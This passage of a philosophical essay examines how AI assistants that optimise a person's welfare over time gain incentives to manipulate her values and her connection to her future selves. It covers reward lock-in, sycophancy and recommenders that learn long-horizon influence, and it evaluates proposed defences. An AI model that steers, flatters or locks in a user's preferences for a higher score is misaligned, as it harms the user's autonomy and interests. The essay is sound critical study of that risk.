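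With a fixed anchor at stage 1, the assistant can raise the weighted total by weakening her connection to later stages that suffer, as with the loan, and by preserving her connection to later stages that are happy. Suppose studying abroad would give a later stage 10 units but reduce its connectedness to stage 1 to 0.5, while staying at home would give it 6 units and a connectedness of 0.9. The assistant values going abroad at 5 (10 × 0.5) and staying at 5.4 (6 × 0.9), so it encourages her to stay, even though she would be happier abroad.

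A developer could prevent this by fixing the weights at stage 1. Going abroad then ranks first for any fixed weight above zero. The weights would be based on a forecast of how connected the stages will be rather than on how connected they turn out to be, but nobody could alter them by changing her.

Freezing the weights doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to control what she wants. If stage 1's verdict dominates, the assistant still gains by preventing changes in her preferences that would hinder it, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They illustrate it with a variant of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. The player initially enjoys only delivering plates of food but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. Putting an onion in a pot would raise the score, but it would also make the player enjoy handling onions, which the player didn't value at the start, so the assistant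 blocks the way. Periodic retraining may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has already locked in may sincerely ask to keep them.

Serving someone's initial values can also mean changing those values. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he has never pursued it. An assistant that serves his initial values should push him into poetry. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him because it still serves his initial values.

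Equal weights don't depend on connectedness, so influence can't change them, but it can still change the scores that the assistant adds up. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one cognitive state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in another. Influence moves the person into the second state. Starting in the first state, three steps of inaction earn 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The assistant therefore chooses influence, even though the person prefers inaction in both states. Putting both states' scores on a common scale might remove this gain, but only if the developer knew which scores were inflated.

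Averaging over every reference stage limits how far anyone can shift the weights by changing connectedness, because each stage is always fully connected to itself. In the three-stage life where connectedness halves with distance, removing all of stage 3's connectedness to the other stages lowers its weight relative to stage 2 only from 0.875 to 0.667. But averaging is no better than equal weights at resisting changes in values.

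### Who does the influencing

People's values can change through their own choices, through events outside their control, or as they get older. Pettigrew (2021) gives examples of each in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* and says that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. The cause of a change matters for an assistant because different causes need different remedies.

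If the assistant is the one influencing the person, its developers can try to remove the incentive by scoring it differently, but this doesn't stop outsiders. A lender could promote a way of life in which people cut their ties with the past every few years, and an assistant that measured connectedness accurately would then recommend more loans. A trader who could previously profit only from well-timed offers could now change the exchange rates directly. Frozen weights protect against such outsiders, but with a moving anchor, their influence on the person changes the assistant's advice.

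The influence can also come from the person herself. The woman might take out the loan and then deliberately break with her past so that the debt feels like somebody else's problem. Nobody has manipulated her, but the later stage loses the same 10 units and has no more say than before. An assistant that checked only for outside influence would not detect the problem.

But an assistant that resisted every change would be just as bad. Giang, in Pettigrew's example, values seriousness in everything. He wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity slightly more, like his friend Gail, and he is sure he would if he spent more time with her. I can't see why his assistant should discourage him from doing so, since he already wants the change, even though it will make him a little less like his present self.

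### Eight objectives for a person who can change

It is often harder to tell which changes an assistant may encourage. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and sincerely approves of what the assistant did, though the Alice who gave the original instruction might have been horrified.

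Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might use, which differ in whose values score each step.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays off even in one step |
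| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Causes lock-in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Can't improve on the natural path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, as long as the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
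| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Still allows some influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer selects | Requires the developer to know which values are right |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rank the result at least as high as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They worked out the best policy under each objective in five small examples. They conclude that every objective either errs towards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The examples are artificial, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

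In one argument, they suggest that no better formula will solve the problem. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. With suitable scores, her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only the scores and the possible changes must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of radicalising Bob.

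We can't tell whether a change was good for someone by counting the surviving links between their earlier and later selves. Becoming a conspiracy theorist presumably breaks more links than taking up exercise, but recovering from an addiction can change a person just as much as joining a cult.

### Evidence from real users

Carroll and colleagues interpret some familiar faults in language models as examples of these incentives. Developers commonly train a model on ratings that people give after reading its responses, when the responses may already have influenced them. This resembles the final-reward objective, and it can teach a model to win approval through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy fits this account but doesn't show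 that a model changes anyone's lasting values, since a model can also please people by agreeing with views they already hold.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up Carroll and colleagues' model and collect evidence that online systems change people. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering which posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

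In a more recent experiment, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026, *Tailored to you*) asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used a model without personalisation, some used one that drew on their earlier conversations, and others used one that drew on a survey they had completed beforehand. People's interactions with the models changed in several ways over the five days, mainly because of repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

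This is a reason not to assume that an assistant without a memory leaves its users unchanged. But we can't learn much about connectedness over decades from five days of people asking for advice. To measure that, researchers would have to track people's memories, aims and traits for years and compare users of different assistants.

### Forecasting the person without the assistant

One defence is to take the weights from a forecast of how the person would have changed without the assistant. If the forecast weight in the loan example is 0.5, the loan is worth −1 however much the assistant changes her. The assistant then gains nothing by weakening her links to the later stage. The natural-shifts objective applies the same idea to values.

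The defence works less well for values than for weights. Without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so his forecast values still support pushing him into a life he will hate. The forecast also preserves whatever was wrong with the person's path. Kanwal and Tran note that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where that path already involves addiction or violence. If an assistant helps a man to stop drinking, the forecast weights will reflect the links he would have kept if he had gone on drinking, and the forecast verdicts will reflect the opinions he would have held.

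### Asking before and after

Another defence is to allow only influence that the person accepts. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. On their test, a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off, as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's objection that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed their values. A blog post also titled *Nudging for Changing Selves* points out that even subliminal messaging or emotional blackmail could pass a test applied only afterwards.

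According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew instead proposes requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Giang's friendship with Gail would presumably pass this test. Bob's conversion fails because he objects beforehand, and Derek's career fails because he objects afterwards.

This test can fail when connectedness sets the weights. Pettigrew wants people to make both judgements using the values they use for decisions, which already give some weight to their other selves. Suppose the assistant weakens the woman's ties to the later stage and also persuades that stage not to mind being in debt. She approves afterwards. She also approves beforehand if she knows that the later stage's weight will be 0.1, because the loan is then worth 3 to her. The test protects the later stage only if her first judgement uses the weight of 0.5 that the stage would have had without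 the influence, and that weight still has to be forecast.

A long series of small changes can also pass. An assistant might shift a user's politics slightly every month, and she might approve both before and after each shift. After ten years she could hold views she would have rejected at the start. Comparing only the first and last stages would reveal this change but miss a bad period in the middle.

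ParetoUD avoids the problem by taking into account every set of values the person could come to have. It can still permit useful influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, although the test doesn't determine which. But the more people can change, the more sets of values have to agree. Over a whole life, someone's possible selves might include both a monk and a gambler, and an assistant that needed the approval of both could do very little.

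### Ignoring gains from influence

A developer could instead make the assistant plan as if it couldn't influence the person. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by Everitt and colleagues (2021), in which the system evaluates the future by the person's current reward function. In the loan example, the assistant would use the weight of 0.5 for every plan, so it would have no reason to estrange the woman from her later self.

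The assistant would also have no reason to avoid weakening her links to later stages by accident. Suppose two ways of cheering her up are worth 4 and 4.1 units to her present stage, and the second also leads her to lose touch with everyone she knows. The assistant would choose the second for the extra 0.1 units, because its calculation treats those links as unaffected. If it later recalculated her connectedness, it would treat the lower figure as an ordinary fact about her when giving advice.

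Optimizing only one step ahead has similar limits. A recommender system that does this gains nothing from changing a user's tastes over months. But Carroll and colleagues describe one that keeps choosing clickbait because it attracts the user now, even though it will leave them disillusioned. A longer horizon would prevent that harm, but it would also reward slower forms of influence.

A system may also optimize over a longer period than it seems to. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are good enough, it comes to behave like one that plans over the whole session. By the same reasoning, an assistant that chose each reply by the predicted chance that the user would renew their subscription could learn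 to influence the user over months, even though it selected only one reply at a time.

### Limits on influence and disclosure

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and often good, so they would limit it rather than try to eliminate it. At each time t, they measure how far the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π have moved from those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

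Here θ_t is the person's preferences at time t, E is an average over possible futures, and d measures distance. They cap both Δ(t) at every time and its sum over the whole period. Both caps could apply to connectedness as well as preferences.

The cap on the sum works badly over a lifetime. If the assistant checks daily, a shift of 0.1 that lasts ten years uses up 365 units of the allowance, while a shift of 0.5 that wears off after a month uses only 15. The cap might therefore allow a lifelong assistant to cause a brief upheaval but not to teach its user a modest lasting habit. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant could push someone at random towards one of two opposite extremes without changing the average.

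Kanwal and Tran propose further constraints, including one that the person should endorse the result at the end. By itself, that constraint would permit an outcome in which Alice eats unhealthily and is content to do so. Another forbids the assistant to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would stop the assistant from telling Alice that fast food is harmless, but not from helping her to care less about the harm.

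Disclosure leaves more of the judgement to the person. An assistant could tell the woman that the weight of her later self has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 since she joined a new group of friends, and that this is why it now recommends the loan. She might decide that the group or the rule is bad for her. I think assistants should disclose this, particularly because it helps protect people from the influence of outsiders whom the developer can't control.

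But disclosure informs only the present stage. The later stage can't object before the loan exists, and the woman may have already changed so much that the news doesn't trouble her. The notice can also influence her. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences in response to questions. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Similarly, someone might hold on to her old self if told that she is losing touch with it, but let it go if told that she is growing.

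### Whether an uninfluenced baseline exists

Several of these defences depend on knowing what the person would have been like without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has the option of doing nothing, but admit that it is hard to say what this means in practice. Social media researchers have the same difficulty, and have compared recommendation systems with chronological posts, random posts, other recommenders and no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open, suggesting that in education it might be a human tutor.

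For someone who uses an assistant every day, "without the assistant" could mean at least three things: that she never had one, that she stops using it today, or that she uses a plainer one. If she has relied on it since she was eighteen, there is no record of her adult life without it. The developer could look at people who don't use assistants, but they may differ from her in other ways, and there may eventually be few of them. She could stop today, but losing an assistant that keeps her diary and reminds her of her friends would itself change her. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that a plainer assistant would change her too.

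The choice matters in the loan example because the loan looks worthwhile whenever the later stage's weight is below 0.4. Suppose the weight would be 0.5 if she had never had an assistant, 0.3 if she stopped using hers today, and 0.45 if she switched to a plainer one. The loan is then worth −1, 1 or −0.5, respectively. All three forecasts could be accurate, so the developer couldn't choose between them by collecting better data.

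A baseline is easier to defend for a single feature over a short time. A developer could switch off photograph reminders for some randomly chosen users for a month and see what they remember. That would measure how the reminders affect people who already use the assistant, but it wouldn't show how connected any of them would have been to their later selves if they had never started using it.
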